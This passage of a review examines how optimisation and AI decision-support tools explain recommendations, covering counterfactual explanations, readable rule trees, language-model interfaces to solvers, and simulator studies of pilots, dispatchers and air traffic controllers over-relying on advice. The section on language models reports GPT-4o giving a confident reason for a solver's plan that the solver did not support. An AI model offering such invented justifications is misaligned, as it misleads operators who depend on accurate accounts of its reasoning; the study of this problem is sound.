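The relative answer was to cut its wheat price from 500 to 29.1 and leave its bean and rice prices unchanged. The cheap wheat would offset the expensive beans and rice, but a buyer free to choose would take only the wheat. The weak answer cut beans from 1,434 to 150 and rice from 1,336 to 75. This produced a tie, and the solver still chose the first supplier. Kurtz and colleagues found no strong answer within two hours. In a larger version of the problem, relative answers took milliseconds and weak ones sometimes took up to a minute. An operator therefore needs to know which kind of answer a display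 shows, because the kind that is quickest to compute doesn't guarantee that the advice would change.

Choosing one route from a list requires whole-number variables. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends the weak and strong versions to such problems. In *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (2023), the explanation changes the circumstances behind the forecast instead of the costs. It finds the conditions under which an expert's usual route would have been better than the program's. If the dispatcher sees those conditions on the latest weather chart, the program is probably working from old data.

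### When the forecast is wrong

A storm moving toward the near-north route at 20 knots would cross the 2-mile margin in six minutes. The delayed radar image in the cockpit might not show this in time.

A display can show the margin as a probability. If errors in the forecast distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 miles, near-north has about a 25% chance of passing inside the limit, while far-north has almost none. The 25% is far more informative than "22 miles", though it isn't quite p, since a flight that passes 19 miles from a storm may not need to divert.

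The fuel comparison depends on the error in the difference between the routes. A headwind error that affects both routes equally leaves the difference at 500 lb. If the two fuel forecasts had independent errors with a standard deviation of 400 lb each, far-north would burn less fuel about one time in five. An operator couldn't tell shared errors from independent ones using a display that gave only a separate error range for each route.

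*Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* warns that the usual sensitivity analysis has shortcomings when the data are rough estimates. One difficulty is timing. Rerunning the program with the storm three miles nearer selects the far-north route, which uses an extra 500 lb of fuel, but this assumes the airline knew about the storm before departure. A crew already flying the near-north route would have to divert, which could use much more fuel.

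### Rules short enough to read

Designers can also restrict the program to a rule that people can read. A prescriptive tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each branch ends in an action. *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) recommends such trees for policies that officials and the people affected need to scrutinise.

A very short decision tree for the three routes might choose the direct route if it stays 20 miles from the storm, and far-north otherwise. Suppose that the direct route is clear on 60 flights in 100, near-north is the best permitted route on 25, and only far-north is permitted on 15. Flights would burn an average of 18,235 lb of fuel with the full optimiser and 18,360 lb with the tree, a difference of 125 lb. Adding a check for whether near-north is permitted would eliminate that difference. But a network with thousands of possible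 routes might need a tree too large for anyone to read.

*Feature-Based Interpretable Surrogates for Optimization* (2024) defends accepting a less-than-optimal solution that is easier to explain, on the grounds that people rely on rules of thumb and seldom look for the exact optimum. *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models* (2022) uses a tree to match each new case to one of a few prepared solutions. *A Framework for Data-Driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization* (2023) instead adds a term for explainability, based on past solutions, to the objective, so the program can choose a somewhat worse route that is easier to justify.

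Operators can find faults in a readable rule before it affects any flights. A dispatcher would see that the short tree never uses near-north. Faults in the data behind the rule are harder to spot. *Optimal Policy Trees* (2020) first estimates what each action would have achieved in past cases, then fits a tree to those estimates. If dispatchers mostly chose far-north on the stormiest days, it will be linked to delays in the records, and an estimate that ignores the weather could produce a tree that avoids it. Some earlier methods assume that past choices within each branch were unrelated to the circumstances of the case. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023), these methods can return trees that violate this assumption, and operators could not detect the violation by reading the tree.

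### Language models as an interface to the solver

Most of these methods require someone who can turn a question into a constraint. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) describes OptiGuide, which uses a language model to do this. The language model writes the code, a solver runs it, and the language model puts the result into words. A survey, *Large Language Models in Operations Research* (2025), reports that OptiGuide was over 90% accurate in Microsoft Azure's supply chain.

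OptiChat adds ready-made functions for standard tasks such as looking up shadow prices. Chen and colleagues tested it on 172 questions about 24 optimisation models. With OpenAI's o3 model, OptiChat correctly answered 89% of all the questions and 78% of the "why not" questions, for which o3 had to write the new constraint itself. Without the ready-made functions, accuracy on sensitivity questions fell from 94% to zero. Language models have improved a great deal since o3, so these figures are probably out of date.

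About two-thirds of o3's mistakes were logic errors, in which it made a valid request that didn't match what the user meant. A dispatcher who asks about the far-north route might get a correct result for a different northern route, worded as confidently as an answer about the right one.

A language model that answers without running the solver may give a reason that has nothing to do with the recommendation. Lera-Leri and colleagues asked GPT-4o why a student's degree plan didn't place a programming course in semester 3. It replied that placing the course there would upset the prerequisites for later courses. But the solver could produce an equally good plan with the course in that semester. Similarly, a language model might tell a dispatcher that the far-north route passes through busier airspace, when the planning program has no data on traffic.

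Lera-Leri and colleagues avoid this by giving the language model the conflict that the solver found. Even then, the explanation may omit some of the reasons. In 65 pairs of explanations about degree plans, GPT-4o mentioned 64% of the relevant constraints when it had them as a plain list, and 84% when the prompt also showed which ones were connected. Both kinds of explanation were hard to read, requiring about 21 years of schooling according to a standard readability formula. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, measure how much a user's "what if" question changes the optimisation model, and provide a benchmark of industrial problems for testing the explanations.

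An interface can show the added constraint and both solver totals next to the text of its answer, such as "Route = far-north; 18,400 lb before, 18,900 lb after". The dispatcher can then confirm that the solver ran the right comparison.

Checking is harder if a language model also wrote the optimisation model. *OptArgus* (2026) points out that a model written this way can reach the correct optimal value without representing the intended problem. For example, a program with a minimum storm distance of 10 miles, entered by mistake instead of 20, would still recommend near-north at 18,400 lb, as the correct program does. The mistake would affect the advice only when the route using the least fuel passed between 10 and 20 miles from a storm. A dispatcher could catch it earlier if the display listed the limits in use.

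### What the model leaves out

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still omit the fact that should decide the case. Suppose the only suitable diversion airport along near-north has just closed its runway, and the program has no data on runway closures. The explanation would state the 500 lb difference, the 2-mile margin and the 20-mile rule correctly, but it would not alert the dispatcher to the closure.

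A dispatcher who already knows about the runway closure could notice that it is missing from a list of the program's inputs. Such a list also helped participants in the forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong. The dispatcher can also ask contrastive questions to find out what they would give up by acting on what they know. Krarup and colleagues accept that a user may finish questioning a plan convinced that their own is better, and a dispatcher who knows the runway is closed could be right to think so.

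Kurtz and colleagues use two public disputes to show why optimisers need explanations, but the disputes were also about what the models should optimise for. Boston's public schools used an optimiser to plan bus routes and start times that would have saved $12 million a year. The plan would have changed the start time at 85% of schools, by a median of one hour, and the city dropped it after strong opposition from some school communities. When Netherlands Railways introduced a new timetable in 2006, staff objected that early versions of their schedules were boring. They accepted the schedules after the company both took this complaint into account in its planning and explained the result better, so it is unclear how much the explanation contributed.

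## Flight-planning experiments with pilots and dispatchers

An explanation can help only if the operator looks at it before settling on an action. Researchers have therefore given planning programs to professional pilots and dispatchers and recorded what they looked at, which routes they chose and how long they took. Some researchers also planted recommendations they knew to be poor, which let them measure appropriate reliance as well as acceptance. But professional pilots are hard to recruit, so most of these experiments compare groups of only eight to ten people.

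### Three ways to plan a route around storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for changing a flight's route after take-off. The program, called the Flight-Planning Test Bed, drew routes on a weather map and could display a forecast for one hour ahead. Ten pilots used each of three versions:

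- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on waypoints, and the program worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- The request version could also find the shortest route within limits that the pilot set on turbulence and precipitation.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, and also proposed a route at the start of each case, using limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

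The experimenters told pilots with the automatic version that they could accept the proposal, keep the original plan or make their own. All 30 pilots worked on the same four cases, in which storms threatened a flight that had recently taken off. The table shows how many pilots, out of ten, chose each route.

| Case | Route | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer's route, fairly close to the storms | 2 | 9 | 9 |
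| 2 | A northern route, which used less fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | The computer's route, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | A northern route, shorter but on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In case 1, all 30 pilots went north of the storms. The sketching pilots never saw the computer's route, but two of them drew it anyway and six others stayed further from the storms. Layton and colleagues considered all of these routes reasonable, so the tool influenced the pilots' choices but didn't make them worse. The tool also affected how many options pilots considered. Six of the ten sketching pilots worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one of the ten pilots using each of the other versions.

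The computer's help was useful in case 2, where the storm to the south looked smaller but a southern route ran into headwinds. Four of the sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots had never opened the wind map and didn't know about the headwinds. If the versions had no effect, differences as large as those in case 2 would occur about 4% of the time, and those in case 1 less than 0.4% of the time.

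The researchers chose case 3 because the automatic recommendation was poor. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the forecast as certain, so it did not account for the possibility that the storms would grow or merge. The same simplification raised costs in Bertsimas and Kallus's shipping problem. A western route was better, and the program would propose it if the pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation. One pilot in the sketching group, three in the request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route.

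The case 3 result is weak evidence on its own. Layton and colleagues reported no significance test for it. Under the kind of test they used in the first two cases, differences at least this large would arise about 30% of the time even if the versions had no effect. Pilots who drew the route by hand could also produce poor plans. One went all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

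Case 4 had no clearly best answer. The northern route saved 368 lb of fuel (about 2%) and three minutes, but an isolated storm was drifting slowly toward it. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, and the version of the program they used made little difference. A program with one fixed trade-off between fuel and clearance from the storm could not have suited both these pilots and those who chose the northern route.

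Whether automatic proposals are worth having depends on how often the program makes a mistake like the one in case 3. As a rough illustration, suppose the less efficient route in case 2 costs $400 and the poor route in case 3 costs $20,000, the figures used earlier for a needless detour and a diversion. Compared with sketching, automatic proposals would save an average of $160 on each flight like case 2, because four more pilots in ten would avoid the mistake. They would cost an average of $6,000 on each flight like case 3, because three more pilots in ten would choose the poor route. If every flight were like one or the other, automatic proposals would lose money once more than about one flight in 38 resembled case 3. The true break-even point could be very different, since these rates come from groups of ten.

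### How an early proposal affects the choice

In case 3, most of the pilots who received the poor proposal looked for alternatives. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. Layton and colleagues thought excessive trust in the computer, though the obvious explanation, was too shallow.

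Several pilots who were given the automatic proposal compared the routes poorly. They looked at the eastern route first and then worked out a western one, but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes over its last third. They went back to the eastern route without considering how the storms beside it might develop. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route had made a similar mistake without any proposal from the computer. He picked one waypoint at a time, each time avoiding the nearest storm, and never compared the two directions as a whole. The automatic proposal gave pilots who reasoned this way a poor route to return to.

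In Case 1, the tool changed what pilots looked at. Pilots using the sketching version had to choose the next waypoint themselves, so at one point they zoomed in and saw that the direct leg passed close to the forecast position of the storms. Some then asked aloud what would happen if the storms moved further north. Eighteen of the 20 pilots using the other versions looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

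This account relies on what the pilots said as they worked and which displays they opened. The researchers had predicted that automatic proposals might make pilots think less about uncertainty in the forecast, and had picked case 3 to test this. They hadn't expected the same effect in case 1, and admitted that they, like the pilots, had overlooked the uncertainty there. If the account is right, telling pilots to be more sceptical may help less than changing the display so they have to look at the storms.

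*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) describes how the team repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) then analysed the dispatchers together with 30 pilots. Brittleness is a program's tendency to fail in situations that its designers didn't anticipate or chose to simplify. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Smith and colleagues concluded that a recommendation weakens this safeguard if it arrives early in the person's own evaluation, because it influences how they assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor recommendation can then strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

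The 30 pilots appear to be the same ones as in the earlier study, so only the dispatchers provide new evidence. The pooled result doesn't show that dispatchers are as susceptible as pilots. Dispatchers plan routes every day and may know better where a planning program goes wrong, but they may also be more used to accepting its plans.

### A plausible airport with no room

Thirty years later, another experiment found a similar problem with a different kind of decision. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, asked 32 pilots from four German airlines to choose diversion airports in a flight simulator. A tablet beside the simulator listed the nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. Each pilot used one of four versions:

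- The table-only version gave this information and nothing else.
- The recommendation version also marked up to three airports as the best options once an emergency began.
- The continuous-support version highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, and adjusted the highlights to suit the emergency, but never recommended an airport.
- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

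In the scenario that tested for overreliance, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land there. The system recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and the usual alternative. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and in the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system had no traffic data. If a pilot asked about traffic, the experimenters replied that Hanover was running out of space. They counted a pilot as overreliant if he or she chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

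| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendations | 6 | 2 |
| Continuous support | 4 | 3 |
| Combined | 3 | 5 |

Six of the eight pilots who had recommendations chose Hanover, compared with one of the eight who had only the table. If recommendations had no effect, an increase this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This is stronger evidence than in case 3, but Zhang and colleagues made three such comparisons, and the 2% figure isn't adjusted for that. The size of the effect is also very uncertain. They estimate that recommendations made pilots six times as likely to make this mistake, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly less likely to 39 times as likely.

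The experiment doesn't show that continuous support is safer than recommendations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between six pilots and four about 60% of the time. Continuous support also introduced its own bias. It highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, which seven of the eight table-only pilots chose. Some pilots thought the runways were safe enough but still found the red hard to ignore. A designer had to decide how wet a runway must be to be highlighted, so the highlights reflected a judgement about what matters even though they didn't recommend an airport.

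Before the scenarios began, the experimenters told all the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table. Similar information helped people in the forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, but here six of the eight pilots given recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The warning may have helped some of the others, but there was no group without it to compare them with.

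The other two scenarios show why the acceptance rate is a poor measure of a recommendation's influence. After an engine failure on a flight from Geneva to London, the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, it recommended Casablanca. All 16 pilots who received these recommendations followed both. But seven of the eight pilots who had only the table also chose Paris, and seven chose Casablanca, so most of the 16 would probably have made the same choices without the recommendations.

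### Explanations, trust and checking

The experiments above did not vary how much the program explained. In Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), 12 airline pilots acted as a "super dispatcher", a proposed ground job supporting aircraft with smaller crews. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended a diversion airport for each aircraft. Each pilot had to land six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios, for a total of 36 diversions.

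The planner gave one of three levels of explanation. At the lowest, the pilot saw only the recommended airport and runway, with basic facts such as runway length and distance. The middle level added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55%. The highest also gave reasons, such as the conditions en route and during the approach. In each scenario, three aircraft had a low-risk option, with an 80% to 100% chance of success. For the other three, the best option had a 40% to 65% chance.

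Pilots' trust, measured by questionnaire, was lowest when recommendations came without an explanation and highest when they included the reasons. Pilots checked the airport's weather broadcast or approach chart for 62% to 65% of recommendations without an explanation, but for only 28% to 44% of those that gave the probability, with or without the reasons. The differences in trust and checking were both statistically significant.

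The probability seems to have caused most of the drop in checking. When the risk was low, pilots looked into other airports 74% of the time without an explanation, 38% of the time with the probability and 37% of the time with the reasons as well. When the risk was high, the figures were 73%, 76% and 78%. Pilots seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the risk without believing it had found the best airport. Adding the reasons increased trust but barely changed how often pilots checked the data or looked for alternatives.

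Explanation had no significant effect on acceptance, although the abstract suggests otherwise. Pilots accepted between 73% and 95% of recommendations across conditions, so there was limited room for an increase. An experiment with 12 pilots could also easily miss a modest effect. Pilots accepted high-risk recommendations significantly less often.

The planner always recommended the safest option it could find, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice. A pilot who saw a 55% chance of success and searched for a better airport would not find one rated higher. Choosing another airport wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, because pilots said that in an emergency they also consider whether an airport has facilities for their airline, which is not one of the main factors in the planner's ratings.

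Less checking saves time when the advice is good but lets more errors through when it isn't. Suppose five in every 100 recommendations rely on an outdated weather report, and checking the current broadcast always reveals the problem. Pilots who check 62% of recommendations would miss about two of the five errors, while those who check 28% would miss between three and four. In that case, the explanation would have increased trust and made the decisions worse. Sadler and colleagues could have tested for this by giving the planner some wrong data.

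Ternus (2024), in *User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios*, found less effect on trust. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing the system to monitor a flight's route and destination and advise the crew. Eighteen pilots flew two scenarios in an Airbus cockpit simulator and received messages about matters such as icing, crosswinds and runway closures. Nine could also open pages showing the data's source, the system's confidence and details of each airport.

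On one trust questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, the group with these pages averaged 3.37 in the first scenario and 3.43 in the second, compared with 3.24 and 3.26 for the other group. None of the overall trust scores differed significantly between the groups. The groups differed significantly on only one individual question, about whether pilots had enough information to trust the system adequately. In the second scenario, those with the extra pages averaged 3.78 on this question, compared with 2.67 for the others. With so many questions, one significant difference could easily be due to chance.

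Two design differences may account for why explanation raised trust in the NASA study but not in DLR's. NASA compared each pilot's answers across all three levels, which makes small changes easier to detect than DLR's comparison of two separate groups of nine. NASA's planner also put its explanation next to the recommendation, while DLR's pilots had to click on a message to read more. Several forgot that they could, so some explanations may have had no effect because nobody read them.

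The DLR study also provides little evidence about whether the pilots made good decisions. Ternus wrote the advice on the display in advance with help from experts, and no working AI was involved. When the crosswind at Munich exceeded the airline's limit, three pilots decided to divert, while most of the others continued and prepared for a possible diversion. The study had no standard for judging which response was better.

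### Advice before or after the pilot's own assessment

The route and diversion experiments both suggest that a recommendation does less harm if the pilot has assessed the situation first. Zhang and colleagues distinguish forward reasoning, in which a pilot works from the facts towards an option, from backward reasoning, in which the pilot starts from a recommended option and looks for reasons to reject it. In the Hamburg scenario, three of the eight pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and thought through the options themselves. Two of them were the only pilots in the group who thought of the traffic at Hanover. Nobody assigned the three to reason this way, so they may just have been more careful than the others.

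The combined version offers a fairer comparison because the researchers decided who would use it. Pilots using it could study the surrounding airports during normal flight, before any recommendation appeared. Three of these eight pilots chose Hanover, compared with six of the eight who had only recommendations. The difference is consistent with the idea that assessing the situation first helps, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

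Assessing the situation first didn't appear to slow pilots down once an emergency began. In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many pilots with the combined version had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone tended to start from the recommended airport and then check whether it was suitable.

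After the engine failure, pilots decided an average of 85 seconds faster with recommendations than with the table alone, 99 seconds faster with continuous support and 119 seconds faster with both. The 85-second difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the three AI versions didn't differ significantly from each other. In the Hamburg scenario, where pilots were under no time pressure, there were no significant differences. Timing started when the pilot opened the emergency display, so it left out the minutes that some pilots spent preparing. This is a reasonable way to measure the delay in an emergency, but it understates the total work.

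Preparation can also go out of date. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine, and by then the aircraft had moved far enough that they had to look at the airports again. Before the Hamburg closure, most pilots had prepared for an emergency requiring a quick landing, so their plans were of little use when they had time to look for a convenient airport near Hamburg.

Explanations can come too late as well. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, argue that an unexpected fault creates more to monitor, more decisions to make and more people to consult, all at once. Early diagnostic programs explained their conclusions only after reaching them, often when operators were busiest. Operators had to stop what they were doing and work out how the explanation fitted with their other displays, so many ignored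 the program. The evidence comes from case studies of incidents and simulations, not a controlled comparison of early and late explanations. But it suggests that a dispatcher following fifteen flights could have the same problem when a line of storms disrupts several of them at once, each with its own recommendation and explanation.

Woods and Patterson also describe how staff on call for space shuttle mission control learned about the current mission before anything went wrong, so they could join in more effectively if a problem arose. Continuous support prepares pilots in a similar way. A dispatcher could likewise review the weather along each route before asking the program for a plan, though this may not be practical for every flight.

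Neither experiment varied timing alone. In the Layton experiment, the request version let pilots study the weather before asking for a route, but they could also ask almost immediately. In case 3, three of these pilots chose the poor route, compared with four of those who received it automatically, and a difference of one pilot is almost no evidence about timing. The combined version in the diversion experiment gave pilots more information as well as an earlier start. To isolate the effect of timing, a researcher would need to give everyone the same displays and recommendation, but ask half of them to make a provisional choice before seeing the recommendation. The experiment would need both good and poor recommendations, because a delay that leads people to reject more of both might not improve their decisions.

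Layton and colleagues suggested a remedy that would not require operators to make their own plan first. The program could show the best route on each side of the storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They cautioned that people might still fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Planning software has since moved in this direction. Skywise (2026) describes a new release of its N-Flight Planning tool that computes several complete routes and lets dispatchers sort them in a table by measures such as fuel burn and distance. The table makes routes easier to compare, but a dispatcher may still sort by fuel burn and pick the first route without looking at the weather.

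## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers

Air traffic controllers usually have less time than dispatchers to consider a recommendation. One of their main tasks is to resolve conflicts, which are situations where two aircraft will come too close unless someone acts. In high-altitude airspace, too close typically means within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict-resolution tool predicts the conflict some minutes ahead and proposes a turn, a climb or descent, or a change of speed. The controller may accept the proposal or do something else. (The collision-avoidance advisories that pilots must follow are a separate, last-minute safeguard.)

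A conflict often has several safe solutions, since the controller can turn either aircraft left or right and send it ahead of the other or behind. A controller may therefore reject sound advice because they would have solved the problem differently. For this reason, several experiments have studied conformance, which is how closely a recommendation matches the solution the individual controller would have chosen.

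### Controllers' own solutions, presented as a computer's

The European research project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice from a program that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such program existed, so the researchers used recordings of human solutions. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 professional controllers from Shannon, in Ireland, first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. Two weeks later, they worked with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. The other half replayed a colleague's solution, which also worked but used a different aircraft, type of change or direction. The researchers rotated the maps and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

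Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. If they were equally likely to accept either kind, a difference this large would arise about 0.5% of the time. They also responded faster to their own solutions, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9.

Even so, controllers rejected about a quarter of their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page gives the number as 61 out of 256 (23.8%), while Westin's dissertation gives 64 (25%), which fits the overall total it reports. By the dissertation's figures, controllers rejected 111 of their colleagues' solutions, so replaying their own removed only about two-fifths of the rejections. A real tool might gain even less from imitation, because an ordinary tool would sometimes agree with the controller by chance, whereas the researchers chose colleagues' solutions that contrasted with the controller's own.

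Acceptance varied almost as much with the amount of traffic. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, which could account for some of the gap.

In some trials the advice took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it, and in others it lapsed unless the controller approved it. The difference in defaults had no detectable effect, because controllers seldom let the time run out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about veto systems in which people have too many cases to review.

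The experiment also can't show whether the controllers were wrong to reject the advice. The researchers told them that the advice would always resolve the conflict but might not be the best solution, and encouraged them to find their own. The researchers did not measure whether the controllers' solutions were better than the advice. A controller who rejected an old solution may have since thought of a better one.

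### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) tested three possible reasons for rejecting automated advice with 14 Swedish controllers. The controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, they might distrust advice from a machine, or the display might not show them why the advice made sense.

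To test their consistency, each controller solved the same crossing conflict four times, hidden among other scenarios. Seven consistently turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four turned it in front, and three did each twice. The details varied more, and only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay of a controller's own solution could therefore match their general approach but propose a turn they wouldn't have made that day.

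Inconsistency probably explains only some of the rejections at Shannon. Controllers there rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions, so they often accepted advice that differed from their own solutions. If they rejected mismatched replays at the same rate and accepted every replay that matched what they would do that day, 58% of the replays would have to be mismatches to produce a 25% rejection rate. It seems plausible that controllers would change the details of a turn that often, but not their general approach.

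In the test of distrust, researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so the label could hardly have affected acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and more like their own solutions, although the advice was the same under both labels. Two controllers also said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one of them explained that there had been no reason to distrust it. The 95% acceptance rate therefore overstates how often the controllers agreed with the advice.

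Nine trainees used two displays in the test of transparency. The simpler one showed which headings would cause a conflict at the aircraft's current speed. The fuller one showed this for every speed the aircraft could fly, which made it easier to see where the other aircraft was. The trainees said the fuller display helped them understand the reasons for a solution, but they accepted no more of the advice with it than with the simpler one.

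The nine trainees accepted 14 of the 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that didn't. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which appears to describe the same group, reports that conformance had no significant effect. A difference of two proposals is too small to confirm or contradict the Shannon result. The advice also matched the trainees' own solutions less closely this time, because the researchers based it on the pattern in a trainee's four solutions instead of replaying one of them.

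### Personal, average and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, set out to build a tool that learned from controllers and to compare its advice with an optimiser's. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, two of whom they left out of the analysis because of faulty data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received three kinds of advice:

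- Personal advice followed the controller's own usual solution.
- Group advice followed the typical solution of the controllers in the study.
- Optimised advice ignored their habits, and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with as little deviation from the planned path as possible.

The researchers combined each kind with three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, a line showed the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations for two conflicts, A and B, and could adjust the advice before accepting it.

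| Controllers and conflict | Passing distance in the optimised advice (nautical miles) | Advice that controllers agreed with most |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group |

Acceptance followed a broadly similar pattern. For conflict A, the Italian controllers generally accepted the optimised advice unchanged and adjusted the other two kinds by a few degrees. The Swedish controllers generally accepted the personal advice unchanged and often adjusted the optimised advice. They also responded faster to personal than to group advice on conflict A, but there were no other significant effects on response time.

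The personal advice for conflict A may not have closely reflected each Italian controller's own approach, which would weaken the Italian result as evidence against conformance. Six attempts at each conflict were too few to train a reliable model of one controller, so the researchers built the personal models from patterns they found in the solutions. Most controllers had varied both the aircraft they turned and the direction. The Italian controllers rated the optimised advice for conflict A as more like their own solution than the personal advice. In all three cases where agreement differed, controllers tended to prefer the advice they considered most like their own solution. However, they rated similarity and agreement at the same time, so they may have called some advice similar because they liked it.

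The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the researchers gave the algorithm different options for timing and passing distance. In Italy it proposed a turn of about 15 degrees early in the scenario. In Sweden its advice came later and left more room between the aircraft. Controllers' responses may depend on how the designer set up the optimiser, so the results can't show how they respond to optimised advice in general.

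Controllers seem to have changed the advised passing distance much less when it was close to the one they usually chose. Westin and colleagues split each national group in half by how close the controllers' usual distance was to the one in the optimised advice. On conflict B, with the fullest explanation, the median change in Italy was zero for the closer half and 2.57 miles for the other half. In Sweden the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

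Explanation had no significant effect overall. Among controllers whose preferred distance differed more from the advice, however, fuller explanations tended to reduce acceptance and agreement, perhaps because the text made the mismatch obvious. This pattern is tentative. The researchers made 84 comparisons between these controllers and the half whose preferences were closer to the advice, and found 11 significant differences, when chance alone would produce about four. In one of the 11, contrary to the pattern, the half further from the advice agreed with it more.

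The study's main measure of performance was the gap between the passing distance the tool advised and the one the controller achieved. A large gap means the controller changed the advice, but not necessarily for the worse. For conflict B in Sweden, both halves of the group reduced the advised distance of 10.5 miles, which may have shortened the flights while keeping the aircraft safely apart.

### When controllers want an explanation

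Two other European projects asked controllers when they would use an explanation. In TAPAS, one group of staff from the Spanish air navigation service tried a tool for planning traffic a day ahead, and another tried a tool for resolving conflicts in live control. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, report that both groups cared more about whether the solutions worked than about how the tool had found them.

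The planning tool delayed flights or capped their altitude so that no sector of airspace had too much traffic, and used a decision tree to explain what it did with each flight. The planners thought this level of detail might help in training and certification, but they wouldn't consult it in daily work. They wanted to see the effect on each sector, such as the delay saved and the number of flights affected. They already relied on an older program that allocates delays automatically, and trusted it because it solved the problem, even though they could not see how it worked.

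The conflict tool listed the aircraft involved, the severity of the conflict and a ranked set of solutions. Controllers said they needed no further explanation and would prefer to see one solution, with the option to ask for more. They tended to accept solutions that resolved the conflict even when they would have chosen a different one. In some runs the tool acted on its own and then malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and took over, but they were well trained and their skills were current. They worried that controllers who only monitored the tool would lose those skills over time, which a three-day trial could not test.

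The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *TAPAS* summary concludes instead that controllers need to understand the tool's solutions more deeply than people in less safety-critical work do. The two accounts are compatible if controllers gain that understanding in training and don't have to read explanations while handling traffic. But TAPAS relied on observation, questionnaires and discussions, and did not compare people trained with explanations to people trained without them.

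*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the ARTIMATION project that compared three displays. The participants were 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. One display showed only the proposed solution. A second added a heat map of the safe and dangerous paths the algorithm had explored. The third was a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last moment at which the controller could act.

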